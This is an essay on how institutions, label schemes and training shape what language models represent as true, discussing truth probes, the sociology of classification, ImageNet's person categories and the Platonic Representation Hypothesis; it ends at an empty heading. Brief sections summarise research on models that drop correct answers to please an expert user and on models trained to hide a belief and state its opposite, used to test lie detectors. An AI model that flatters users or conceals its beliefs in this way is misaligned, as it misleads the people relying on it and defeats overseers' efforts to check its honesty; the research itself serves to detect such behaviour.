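# How institutions and economic incentives shape what AI models represent as true

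## How a language model gets its concepts, and what it means to represent something as true

An institution is a lasting organisation or set of rules, such as a state, a market, a firm or a profession. Its influence on a language model is its effect on the categories the model uses, the statements the model treats as true and how it words them. The influence is direct when the institution controls the company that builds the model, and indirect when it works through the text and ratings the model learns from. A language model is a program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions.

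Writers disagree about how much institutions and economic incentives shape what models represent as true. Some hold that social structure determines a model's categories. Others hold that capable models arrive at much the same picture of the world regardless of who builds them. A third group holds that institutions influence models to a measurable degree. All three views need an account of how a model acquires a category and what would show that it represents a statement as true.

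An institution's decision reversed the answer that a schoolbook has to give about whether Pluto is a planet. Astronomers discovered Pluto in 1930 and for decades counted it among the planets. In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union (IAU) voted for a definition under which a planet in the Solar System must orbit the Sun, have enough mass to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition, so the IAU calls it a dwarf planet. Its orbit, mass and shape had not changed. The members also rejected a proposal that would have kept the sentence "Pluto is a planet" true by making dwarf planets a kind of planet, and many planetary geologists still count Pluto as one. One may say that the sentence became false, or that the word "planet" changed its meaning and nobody ever refuted the old claim.

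### Label schemes and learned concepts

An ontology, as used here, is the set of kinds, properties and relations that a system uses to divide up the world. For a language model, the word can mean two different things. One is a label scheme, a written list of categories that people must use when they annotate data. The IAU's resolution could serve as a label scheme with the entries "planet", "dwarf planet" and "small Solar System body". An annotator (a person paid to label data or rate a model's answers) whose form lists these categories must tick "dwarf planet" for Pluto, even if she disagrees with the ruling.

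*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) describes how a model represents words. The model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. You can think of the list as a point in a space with many dimensions, where words that occur in similar contexts lie near one another. Later stages of the computation, called layers, move the point to fit the surrounding words, so "play" has one representation in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play". "Pluto" should likewise be represented differently in a sentence about orbits and in one about Disney's dog. Nobody writes down these learned concepts or gives them official boundaries. A concept can lie close to both "planet" and "dwarf planet", while the annotator's form requires a choice between them. The annotator's labels may well shape the concept if they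 enter the training data, but the form alone can't show which concept the model has learned.

### From an institution to an answer

People write much of the text about Pluto under the rules of an institution, such as a publisher, a journal or a school board. Reference books from before the 2006 vote to reclassify Pluto list nine planets, while most later ones list eight. A model's developer then chooses which sources, languages and years to collect text from, and removes what looks like low-quality text. A collection with many scanned old books will contain more sentences that list nine planets than a collection of recent web pages.

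Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes next. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe the procedure in plain terms. The developer's software gives the model the beginning of a passage, the model predicts the next token, and the software adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that the token which really came next would have received a higher probability. Over a whole passage the model's probability is a product,

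P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁),

and training raises this product for the passages in the collection. The quantity depends on the text alone. If an author in 1985 wrote that Pluto is the ninth planet, "planet" is the right prediction for that passage, and it stays right after the IAU's vote.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. In the best-known method, the model produces several answers to a question, people rate them, and the developer trains the model towards the higher-rated answers. This usually involves a reward model, a second model that learns to predict what raters will like. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their errors, and that one trained for high ratings may produce errors that raters cannot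 detect. Raters instructed to follow the IAU would favour "dwarf planet" even when a geologist had asked the question.

Instructions given to a model during use do not change its parameters. A planetarium that runs an assistant for its visitors can begin every conversation with an instruction to use the IAU's definition of a planet, and a visitor can ask for the answer as it stood in 1990. The model then computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats these steps until the answer is complete. If the assistant calls Pluto a planet, the cause may lie at any point along this path, and the answer alone does not show which.

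### What training can change

Training can affect whether a model has a concept at all. A model trained only on text from before the IAU voted to define dwarf planets would have little basis for forming that category, although it could have learned that Pluto is small and round. One could test for the concept by checking whether the model groups Pluto with Ceres, another dwarf planet, and separates them from Mercury and the lumpier asteroids.

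A model's concepts do not by themselves determine which statements it treats as true. A model may have accurate concepts of planet and dwarf planet and still treat "Pluto is a planet" as true, for instance because its training data contains more older books than newer ones, or because it has learned how geologists use the word "planet".

Training can also change valence, meaning how favourable an answer is to the person or institution it describes. "Astronomers tidied up a muddled category" and "a committee stripped Pluto of its rank" report the same vote and agree about Pluto's present status, but the first is more favourable to the IAU. Sometimes training changes only the wording. "Dwarf planet", "trans-Neptunian object" and "former ninth planet" all fit Pluto under the current definition, and an assistant may have picked up its preference for one of them from a profession, a newspaper's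 house style or a rating guide.

A model's wording can change without changing its concepts or what it treats as true, but people often confuse the three. If a government gets a model to avoid a word, the model may still have the concept. A model can also describe a company warmly without having false beliefs about the company's accounts. Evidence about wording is easy to collect by counting words, but finding out whether a model treats a statement as true requires another method.

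### Answers, probabilities and probes

The simplest way to find out what a model represents as true is to ask it. But its answer also depends on its instructions, the ratings used to train it and who is asking. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked models science and mathematics questions with no context, then asked again with an invented biography of an expert user who named a preferred answer. They collected cases in which the model dropped its original answer for the user's, even though its parameters had not changed. Similarly, a user who introduces herself as a planetary geologist might get a different answer about Pluto.

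A researcher can instead compare the probabilities the model gives to "Pluto is a planet" and "Pluto is not a planet". This avoids some of the effects of manners and of how a reply is worded, but it measures how likely the text is, and likely text is not always true. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) shows this with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. For statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", the correlation between truth and probability was 0.85. For the same statements with "not" added, it was −0.63, and for negated statements about the meanings of Spanish words it was −0.89. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", the model gave France a higher probability than any other country.

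A probe looks inside. It is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the model's internal activity while the model processes a statement. In the commonest version the activity at some layer is a list of numbers h, the probe is another list w of the same length, and the probe's verdict is

p(true) = σ(w · h),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The list w defines a direction in the space of activity, and statements whose activity lies far along it count as true. A probe does not depend on what the model is willing to say. It can still go wrong in two ways: it may pick up some other property that goes along with truth in the statements used to train it, and it may find information that is present in the activity but plays no part in the model's output.

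### A direction for truth

Burns and colleagues found such a direction without telling the probe which statements were true. They wrote out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". To stop the probe from simply reading the last word, they subtracted from each version the average activity of all the versions with that answer. They then looked for a direction that assigned probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ to the two versions so as to make

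(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

as small as possible on average. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation, and the second rules out the useless solution of giving 0.5 to everything. Over five models and ten sets of questions the probe was right 71.2% of the time, against 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe that had the correct labels. When Burns and colleagues put a run of wrongly answered questions in front of the real one, the answers of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while the probe held steady at 83.8%. Most of the other models withstood the misleading prefix anyway, so this last result rests on one model.

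Marks and Tegmark used labeled statements and a simple method, subtracting the average activity for false statements from the average for true ones to get a direction. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers sorted true from false statements about Spanish vocabulary with more than 95% accuracy, so the direction cannot have been about numbers only. They also derived a direction from statements about cities and the negations of those statements, then added it to the model's activity while the model read a false statement about a Spanish word and labeled it true or false. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85. Subtracting the direction to make the model call true statements false scored 0.97. However, a direction derived from probable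 and improbable text, with no reference to truth, scored 0.70 on the test where the truth direction scored 0.85. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and probability almost coincide for the statements in that test.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism by which predicting text could produce such a direction, and demonstrates it in a very small model. Each line of the artificial training text makes two claims, and either both have the correct ending or both have endings drawn at random. A model that represents whether the first claim is correct can better estimate the probability that the second ends correctly, so training favours representing correctness. If ordinary text works in a similar way, what a model learns to treat as true will depend partly on which claims appear together. For example,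 reference books from before 2006 that were right about Jupiter also called Pluto a planet, so a model trained on them might represent both claims as true.

### The objection that the probe tracks something else

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested the method of Burns and colleagues and one by Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained probes on labelled statements. Both failed in basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained no negations, and when Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences with "not" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

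Researchers can fix that by adding negations to the training data, as Marks and Tegmark did. The conceptual half of the objection is harder to answer. To train or check a probe, a researcher needs statements whose truth nobody disputes. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that on such statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, being true and believed by most Westerners, or being accepted by the scientific community. Researchers therefore can't tell from a good score which of these properties the probe has found. The consistency test of Burns and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because whatever most Westerners believe will also tend to obey the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite values. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" in their own results.

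This matters much more for the study of institutions than the trouble with "not" does, because schools, newspapers and professional bodies help create common belief and scientific acceptance. "Paris is in France" has every candidate property, but "Pluto is a planet" is false by the IAU's ruling and true by the usage of many planetary geologists. A probe that tracked either standard could have passed the earlier tests with the same score.

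### When a representation counts as a belief

Some critics think the search for beliefs in language models is misguided, because a model only predicts sequences of words and so cannot believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's aim with the means it uses. Natural selection favours reproduction, but it produced animals that track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. Whether a model tracks truth as a means to predicting text is then an empirical question. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for answering it, each of which a representation can meet to different degrees.

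- Accuracy: the values that a probe reads off should be mostly right on statements where one would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the values should fit together logically. "Pluto is a planet" and "Pluto is not a planet" should receive opposite values, a mere rewording should make no difference, and the method should also work for sentences joined by "and" or "or".
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the values should work across subjects, for planets as well as for cities and numbers.
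- Use: the model should draw on the representation in producing its output. If a researcher shifts the model's activity so that "Pluto is a planet" moves from false to true, the number of planets in its answers ought to change too.

Herrmann and Levinstein point out that accuracy can be tested only on claims with an agreed answer, which rules out claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct." Yet disputed claims are where we would most like to know how an institution has affected a model. The best we can do is validate a probe on settled claims and then apply it to disputed ones, so any conclusion about the disputed claims depends on whether uniformity holds.

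### Whether the directions hold across topics and conversations

Work since 2025 gives a mixed picture, with fairly good results on negation. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that the failure lay more with the models than with the probes, and tested a series of increasingly capable models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that Bao and colleagues found strong transfer across simple logical changes to a statement and weaker transfer to general question sets. Poulis and colleagues' own experiments explain part of the earlier failure. In a Llama model with 32 layers, probes trained on plain statements about cities classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, however, they got negated statements almost exactly backwards, so at those layers they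 were picking up something about the form of the sentence. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both plain and negated statements.

Poulis and colleagues also found that the directions work best when the model only has to recall a fact. When a statement required counting or several steps of arithmetic, a usable direction appeared later in the network and transferred less well. Instructing the model to judge correctness also changed the direction. A model might recall that Pluto is a dwarf planet or work it out from the IAU's three conditions, and a single probe may not read both cases equally well.

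Ying and colleagues argue that both sides of the debate over uniformity are right. They built sets of statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or by common moral judgement, and found that a probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. The same probes did little better than chance at spotting cases in which a model had changed its answer to please an expert user, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them. So a general direction exists, but training on one kind of truth does not reliably find it. The general direction did less well on the criterion of use. In a smaller Llama model, pushing the activity along it made the model slightly worse at preferring correct answers to factual questions, while most of the directions specific to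 one kind of truth helped slightly. These small effects seem at odds with the large ones Marks and Tegmark found, though the tasks differed. Marks and Tegmark asked the model to label a statement, while Ying and colleagues measured which answer it favoured.

Ying and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. They tested whether probes trained on ordinary truths could detect answers changed to please a user. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the probes scored 0.74 before post-training and only 0.62 in the chat version. At least for this kind of falsehood, the result counts against Schüle's view that post-training leaves the internal representation largely unchanged.

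Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether a belief must be stable over time. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this matters. The researchers found a direction for factuality in Gemma 3, a Google model, and made sure it still separated true answers from false ones when a prompt told the model to answer everything with the opposite of the truth. Then they replayed a conversation in which an assistant discusses its own consciousness. By the end, the model's representations of answers on that topic had moved to the opposite side of the direction, while those of basic scientific facts stayed roughly where they were. When the script had two copies of a model argue for and against their own consciousness, the representations swung back and forth with each speaker. Science-fiction stories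 clearly framed as fiction had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change of belief, which seems right at least for the two-speaker script. The reversal was strongest in the largest model they tried and nearly absent in the smallest, so we can't assume it will disappear as models grow.

Tests of probes as lie detectors support the same conclusion. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and state its opposite. Detectors had worked steadily better on larger models across a set of 31 that were told to lie. On the 13 trained models, the detectors that relied on internal activity or probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the models' written reasoning still scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to confirm the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current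 detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked models to speak as characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes they tried failed, especially where the correct and the incorrect answer came from the same character. Their remedy is training data in which truth no longer goes along with the properties that usually accompany it. For popular misconceptions about chemistry one can see how to build such data. "Pluto is a planet" is harder, because somebody has to label the sentence true or false before it can go in, and the label will follow either the IAU or the geologists.

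## The view that social structure determines a model's categories

Some people hold that social structure determines a model's categories. On this view, every label, even one that nobody disputes, depends on whose categories the annotator follows, as the label for "Pluto is a planet" does. People sort the world into kinds that come from their society's divisions of kinship, rank and occupation. They write text and label data in those terms, and a model trained on this material learns the same kinds. Those who hold the view seldom think a government or company plans this. They attribute it to ordinary habit, which is also why people rarely notice it.

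### Classes of things and classes of people

The view took its classic form in French sociology at the start of the twentieth century. In *Primitive Classification*, the English translation of a 1903 essay, Durkheim and Mauss (1963) asked where people got the idea of sorting things into classes that fit inside wider classes. They accepted that anyone can tell left from right or notice that two things are alike. But they thought people needed a model to build a complete system, in which every kind belongs to a wider one, and that neither nature nor the individual mind provides such a model.

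Durkheim and Mauss argued that people modelled their first categories on their social groups. Many of the Australian societies they discussed consisted of two halves, called moieties, and each moiety contained several clans. Members of these societies assigned animals, stars and other things to the same groups as people. Durkheim and Mauss concluded that "the first classes of things were classes of men", with the moiety as the first genus and the clan as the first species. On their account, kinds fit inside wider kinds because sub-clans fit inside clans and clans inside moieties, and things of one kind belong together because people originally thought of them as relatives. They even traced the idea that everything forms a single universe to the experience of belonging to a single society.

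This explains how a classification is structured but not why a particular thing belongs to a particular class. Durkheim and Mauss attributed that to shared feeling. The Zuñi, a people of the American Southwest, divided space into regions, each with its own colour and animal. Durkheim and Mauss held that people divide space this way because each region has its own emotional value for the group.

Durkheim and Mauss also limited the thesis in two ways that its later users tend to forget. They excluded practical groupings, such as animals of the water, the air and the ground, which people had probably always made according to how they caught the animals. They also thought the influence of collective feeling had weakened as science developed, leaving more room for individual reflection, although the habit of thinking in nested groups survived. Much of the text language models learn from is practical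 or scientific, so the claim that social structure determines how a model classifies fish or metals goes further than Durkheim and Mauss did.

### Needham's objection and Bloor's reply

Rodney Needham, the Oxford anthropologist who translated the essay, argued in his introduction that it fails to establish its thesis. If social divisions cause conceptual ones, societies with the same organisation should classify things in the same way. Durkheim and Mauss never made this comparison, and their own cases count against them. The people of Port Mackay in Queensland had four marriage classes but sorted the world into two kinds, as societies with only two moieties did. The Wakelbura also had four marriage classes but sorted the world into four kinds. The Arunta had eight classes and no complete classification. Durkheim and Mauss supposed that the Arunta had once had a complete classification, which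 broke up along with the clans, but they had no evidence for this.

Even a perfect match between a society's structure and its classifications would not show which caused the other. Needham pointed out that systems of classification vary much less around the world than the societies that use them. He thought this suggested that any causal link would run from the classification to the social order, but he preferred to say that the same principles of order appear in both and that neither is the cause. He also objected that people who model their categories on their clans must already see the clans as classes, so they cannot have got the notion of a class from the clans.

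The best reply is about what determines a particular classification, not where the ability to classify comes from. The sociologist David Bloor gave this reply in *Durkheim and Mauss Revisited*, which treats a system of classes as held together by simple laws such as "fire is hot" or "wood floats". If someone finds a piece of wood that sinks, people can give up the law, decide that the thing is not really wood, or allow an exception. Observation alone does not determine which option they choose, and Bloor argued that social aims often do. His main example was seventeenth-century physics, in which he claimed that Boyle and Newton arranged their basic laws and categories to suit their religious and political beliefs.

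Pluto's case fits this pattern quite well. In 2005 astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, a body about Pluto's size that also orbits beyond Neptune. The discovery made it hard to leave the classification of planets unchanged. Astronomers could either count Eris as a tenth planet and expect more to follow, or narrow the definition of a planet, and they decided by vote.

Bloor's reply answers the logical difficulty, since people may be born able to classify and still learn their particular classes from others. However, it supports a more modest thesis than Durkheim and Mauss's, namely that society determines which classification people adopt from among those that fit the facts. The range of classifications that fit will differ from one subject to another. Needham also allowed for differences of degree. He thought that social and symbolic order match closely in societies whose rules prescribe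 the group a spouse must come from, and hardly at all in societies that trace descent through both parents.

Needham's comparison is much easier to make with AI models, because a researcher can train two of them on the same photographs with different label schemes and see what differs. The scheme also exists before the model, so the direction of cause between them is clear. His objection still applies to the scheme itself, because a list of categories may match both the divisions of the society that produced it and real differences between the things listed.

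### How a habit becomes a fact

*The Social Construction of Reality* (Berger and Luckmann, 1966) gives an account of how a social arrangement comes to look like part of nature, which Durkheim and Mauss said little about. The account begins with habit. A person who repeats an action settles into one way of doing it and stops considering the alternatives. When two people live together, each comes to see the other's habits as what a person of that type does. Berger and Luckmann call any shared pattern of this kind an institution, so their use of the word covers more than states, markets, firms and professions.

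The two people who began the habit remember starting it and know they could change it, but for their children it was there from the start, so "this is how these things are done" becomes a fact about the world. Explaining it to the children makes the parents believe it more firmly too. Berger and Luckmann's main example is language. A small child thinks that a thing is what people call it and could not have another name. They summarize the process by saying that people produce society, encounter it as an objective reality, and are then shaped by it.

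Like the children in this story, a language model had no part in making the categories in its training text. It learns them as regularities to predict, just as it learns that dropped objects fall. But the children hear one version from two adults, whereas a large collection of text also contains the arguments in which people made, attacked and changed their categories. Training on both the IAU's resolution and the geologists' complaints gives a model some evidence that "planet" is a convention.

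In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Bowker and Star studied classifications backed by offices, budgets and forms, including the international list of causes of death and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. They argue that maintaining such a system takes a great deal of work, which most people never see until the system breaks down or someone contests it. They also argue that every category favours some point of view and silences another, which they consider inescapable and not bad in itself, but dangerous because it is an ethical choice.

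In two cases from the United States, an organised group changed an official category or helped to change it. Gay and lesbian campaigners lobbied the American Psychiatric Association until it stopped listing homosexuality as an illness in its manual of mental disorders. In 1997 the federal government decided to let people choose more than one race on its forms. People who considered themselves multiracial had marched for the change, while many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed it because they feared losing distinctions on which policy depended. These cases are a problem for the view that social structure leaves no alternative. A defender can answer that the campaigns were part of a change in the structure, but if every change of category is treated as a change of structure, no evidence could count against the view.

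Bowker and Star also cite the anthropologist Allan Young's remark that psychiatrists use the manual's terms with one another and with their accounting departments, though they often don't believe in the categories. Clinical notes would repeat those terms constantly but contain few signs of the writers' doubts, so a model trained on them could easily learn the terms and treat the diagnoses as real kinds.

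### ImageNet's categories for people

Critics who apply these ideas to AI often begin with ImageNet, a collection that grew to about 14 million labelled photographs and that researchers used for years to train and compare image classifiers. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) introduced it in *ImageNet* and took its categories from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists at Princeton University began in the 1980s. WordNet groups words with the same meaning and places each group under a more general one, so that "poodle" comes under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". The ImageNet team searched the web for pictures of each noun and paid online workers to check that each picture matched the noun, but gave them no way to reject the noun as a category.

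This works well enough for visible things such as poodles, but WordNet's compilers were describing the English language and had no reason to ask whether a noun names something a photograph can show. The branch for "person" had 2,832 categories, including "kleptomaniac" and "failure", and the workers matched photographs of real people to many of them.

In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen (2019) argued that ImageNet's scheme for classifying people is political at every level. They objected to the insults and slurs among its categories, but mainly to the assumption that a photograph shows what kind of person someone is. They compared this to physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from faces. To illustrate the problem, they put a program called ImageNet Roulette online, which applied the categories to pictures that visitors uploaded.

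Several of ImageNet's own researchers then audited the branch in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2020). They judged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories unsafe because the word is offensive in itself or may offend when applied to a stranger's photograph. They set out to remove these categories along with about 600,000 images. They then asked raters how easy each of the remaining 1,239 categories is to picture, and only 158 scored at least 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. By these two standards, about one in eighteen of the original categories was inoffensive and could plausibly be shown in a picture.

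The case is good evidence that a label scheme can bring distinctions into a dataset that nobody intended. It also supports something close to determination for image classifiers of this type, which can only output labels from a fixed list. But most research with ImageNet used a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which were for people: baseball player, scuba diver and groom. The argument also does not apply directly to language models, which have no such list and can output both a definition of "kleptomaniac" and a caveat that nobody can recognise a kleptomaniac from a photograph.

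### Whose judgement a label records

In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) found that people who label images for computer vision had little room for their own judgement. They were testing an explanation developers often give for skewed datasets, that annotators' personal biases are to blame. They spent several weeks at two labelling companies, one in Argentina and one in Bulgaria, watching the work and interviewing annotators and managers. The client decided on the categories and sent instructions. Annotators who were unsure about an image asked a supervisor, who tried to work out what the client wanted. When people disagreed about what something meant, the more senior person's interpretation prevailed.

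Most people at the companies took it for granted that the client, who was paying, decided what the labels meant. The fieldwork is consistent with Berger and Luckmann in that a category chosen by someone in the client's office, perhaps to suit a product, reached the annotator as a plain description of what was in the picture. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) extended the work to 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews, mostly about labelling that firms had outsourced to Latin America. It describes how workers' dependence on the pay discouraged them from questioning a category, even one that made little sense where they lived.

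This is direct evidence of how an economic relationship leads to a label, which Durkheim and Mauss did not have for their cases. But it covers only the datasets, because neither study trained models to test how the labels affected them. The instructions also leave some room for individual judgement, since experiments find measurable differences between groups of annotators.

### AI and the organisation of labour

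In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli traces the influence of social structure beyond labels to the design of AI itself. He argues that this design imitates the organisation of labour, and that the usual history, in which engineers imitate the brain, is wrong. On his account, managers first observe how people work together and break the work into simple steps. Engineers then build machines that carry out those steps, and the machines preserve the original arrangement of labour.

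Pasquinelli's early example is the mathematician Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculators in nineteenth-century England. In the 1790s, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had organised the calculation of mathematical tables like factory work. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into sums, and a large third group only added and subtracted. Babbage knew of this workshop and designed his Difference Engine to do the third group's work. Pasquinelli traces neural networks to a similar source, arguing that the perceptron, an early network that Frank Rosenblatt presented in the 1950s, mechanised statistical methods that psychologists had developed to measure and rank people's mental abilities.

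Babbage's case meets Needham's objection about direction, because Babbage himself wrote about de Prony's division of labour as an example to follow. The history explains why people built a particular kind of machine, but not what such a machine will learn from a given body of text. Networks with the same design learn chess, protein structures and French, and the organisation of nineteenth-century workshops doesn't explain the differences between what they learn. Moving from Pasquinelli's history to a claim about a model's concept of a tree requires evidence about that concept.

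### How chatbots and image generators picture a tree

Haghighi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Ontologies in Design*, looked for evidence of this kind in the output of finished systems. They distinguish objections to a system's values from objections to its ontology. Someone who complains that an image generator never sets its trees in Iran is objecting to its values. An ontological objection concerns what a tree is, such as whether it includes its roots and the fungi through which it exchanges water and carbon with other trees.

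Haghighi asked ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o model, for a picture of a tree, and it drew a single trunk with spreading branches and no roots. When she added that she was from Iran, it drew a tree with stereotyped Iranian patterns in a desert, again without roots. Roots appeared only when she began her request with "everything in the world is connected", according to *When AI Imagines a Tree* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The team made these pictures as an illustration and published one for each prompt, so they do not show how often ChatGPT leaves out the roots.

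The team developed 14 questions for the chatbots in an open-ended session with GPT-3.5, then put each question once to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Bard. Some questions were about the definition of ontology, some were about the outlook contained in the chatbot's training data, and one was "What is a human?" At least two researchers analysed the answers separately before the team compared interpretations.

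Bard answered the question about humans by saying that no single answer is universally accepted, but every definition the four chatbots gave started from the human being as a biological individual. Bard described humans as interconnected beings only after the researchers told it to consider non-Western ontologies. The researchers also asked what outlook a person would form by memorising all of a chatbot's training text. The answers named mostly Western traditions, which they listed individually as individualist, humanist and rationalist. They tended to group other traditions together as "Indigenous ontologies" or "African ontologies". There were exceptions, such as when Bard and GPT-4 both mentioned Asase Yaa, Mother Earth in the cosmology of the Akan people of West Africa.

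Haghighi and colleagues conclude that other ontologies are present in the training data but stay hidden by default, so adding more varied data would not be enough to bring them out. They also doubt that prompting can bring them out properly. They imagine a school where the art teacher believes that all things are connected and always draws trees with roots. One child draws the roots because she has understood the teacher's stories, while another copies them from a friend. They think a chatbot that produces an "Indigenous" answer on request is like the second child.

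The paper's stated aim was to bring assumptions to light, not to conduct an exhaustive audit, though Stanford HAI calls it a systematic analysis. With only one answer to each question, readers can't tell a stable default from a chance result, and all four chatbots are now several generations old. What a chatbot says about its ontology may also reflect little more than how its developers trained it to talk about itself. Bard said that its model of the world adjusts as it encounters new data, but a model's parameters don't change during a conversation. Copilot avoided so many questions about its own outlook that the team suspected a fixed rule.

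The team's other analysis avoids this problem because it deals with published code. Generative Agents is a simulation in which a language model controls 25 characters. Its software selects which memories a character recalls by scoring them for recency, relevance and importance. The language model assigns the importance score, and the developers' example gives eating breakfast a low score and a romantic break-up a high one. Only events from the characters' waking hours are scored, so a dream can never count as important, although in many cultures it would. These categories come from the designers, and a developer could change them without retraining the language model. They are evidence of assumptions in the software around a model, but provide little evidence about the concepts inside it.

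### The strong claim and the weak claim

This literature contains two different claims. The strong claim is that social structure determines a model's concepts, so that nothing else could have changed them much. The weak claim is that social structure affects a model to some degree, large or small, and that other influences can outweigh it. Durkheim and Mauss make the strong claim about the origin of human categories, and Pasquinelli comes close to making it about the design of machines. The arguments in Bowker and Star's work and in the audit of ImageNet require only the weak claim.

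Both claims predict that a model's default answers will reflect the society that produced its training data. Either would lead us to expect a model to show a tree without roots or treat a human being as always a separate individual, so critics cannot decide between the claims by collecting more examples of this kind.

The strong and weak claims make different predictions about how concepts vary between models. Suppose a developer trains two models on text from one society, but selects the text differently or gives the annotators different instructions. The strong claim predicts nearly the same concepts in both models, whereas the weak claim allows them to differ. Now suppose the text comes from two societies with very different economies and family systems. The strong claim predicts different concepts throughout, including concepts of stones and rivers. The weak claim predicts that differences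 will be largest for kinds that exist because people recognise them, such as debtors or marriage classes, and smallest where the effects of a mistaken classification would soon reveal it, as with edible and poisonous mushrooms.

The strong and weak claims also differ on what a model can do when someone asks it to depart from its default categories. If the strong claim is right, a model should be unable to reason with a category that cuts across the divisions of the society that produced its training text, even if it can repeat the words. If the weak claim is right, the model may be able to reason with such a category but be unlikely to use it unprompted. The roots in the fourth picture and Bard's interconnected humans fit the weak claim more easily, but a defender of the strong claim can reply, with Haghighi and colleagues, that the system has only copied a friend's drawing. A better test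 would check whether the new category affects the model's other answers. For example, if a model has accepted that a tree includes its connections to other trees, its answer about what happens when someone fells a tree should mention the effects on neighbouring trees.

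## The view that models converge on the structure of the world

People who hold that models converge think capable models develop similar concepts because they all model the same world, and that it matters little who built them or which society supplied the text. For example, trees burn when dry and fall when someone cuts through the trunk, whatever categories a society uses. A model that predicts text about trees, or pictures of them, will do better if it represents these facts. Proponents of convergence think the same is true of most things.

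*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of this view. It proposes that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and the better a model predicts them, the more it has to represent the world that produced them.

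### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues offer three reasons for convergence, based on the tasks a model has to perform, its size and its bias toward simple solutions. Each added task rules out some representations, so models that can do many things have fewer ways to differ. For example, many representations are good enough to tell cats from dogs, but far fewer also work for estimating an animal's weight and continuing a story about a vet. Predicting text from the whole web involves a very large number of tasks.

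A small model may also be unable to express the best representation, in which case two small models will learn different approximations to it. Larger models are more likely to learn the best representation, if there is one, and so to match each other. Size alone would also let two models fit their data in different, needlessly complicated ways. But deep networks tend towards simple fits, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency grows stronger with size.

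The argument from tasks seems the strongest of these, but it depends on what the tasks are. For example, a model that predicts a ministry's press releases well has to represent the ministry's categories.

Huh and colleagues also work through a simplified case mathematically. Suppose the world is a series of events, and each event produces exactly one image and one sentence, either of which is enough to identify it. A model learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. In the best solution, the similarity between observations a and b equals, up to a constant,

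log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ],

where P(a, b) is the probability of finding the two close together. If red and orange each make up 10% of observations, chance alone would make 1% of nearby pairs red with orange. If the true figure is 4%, their similarity is log 4. Because every image corresponds to one event and one sentence, these probabilities are the same for images as for sentences. A model trained only on images and one trained only on text would therefore learn the same similarities.

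"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tests this view on colour. It maps colours in three-dimensional space according to how often they occur within four pixels of each other in a collection of small photographs, and makes similar maps of 20 colour words from language models. Both kinds of map roughly reproduce the layout of colours in human perception, with similar colours near each other, although the language models had learned only from text.

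### Counting shared neighbours

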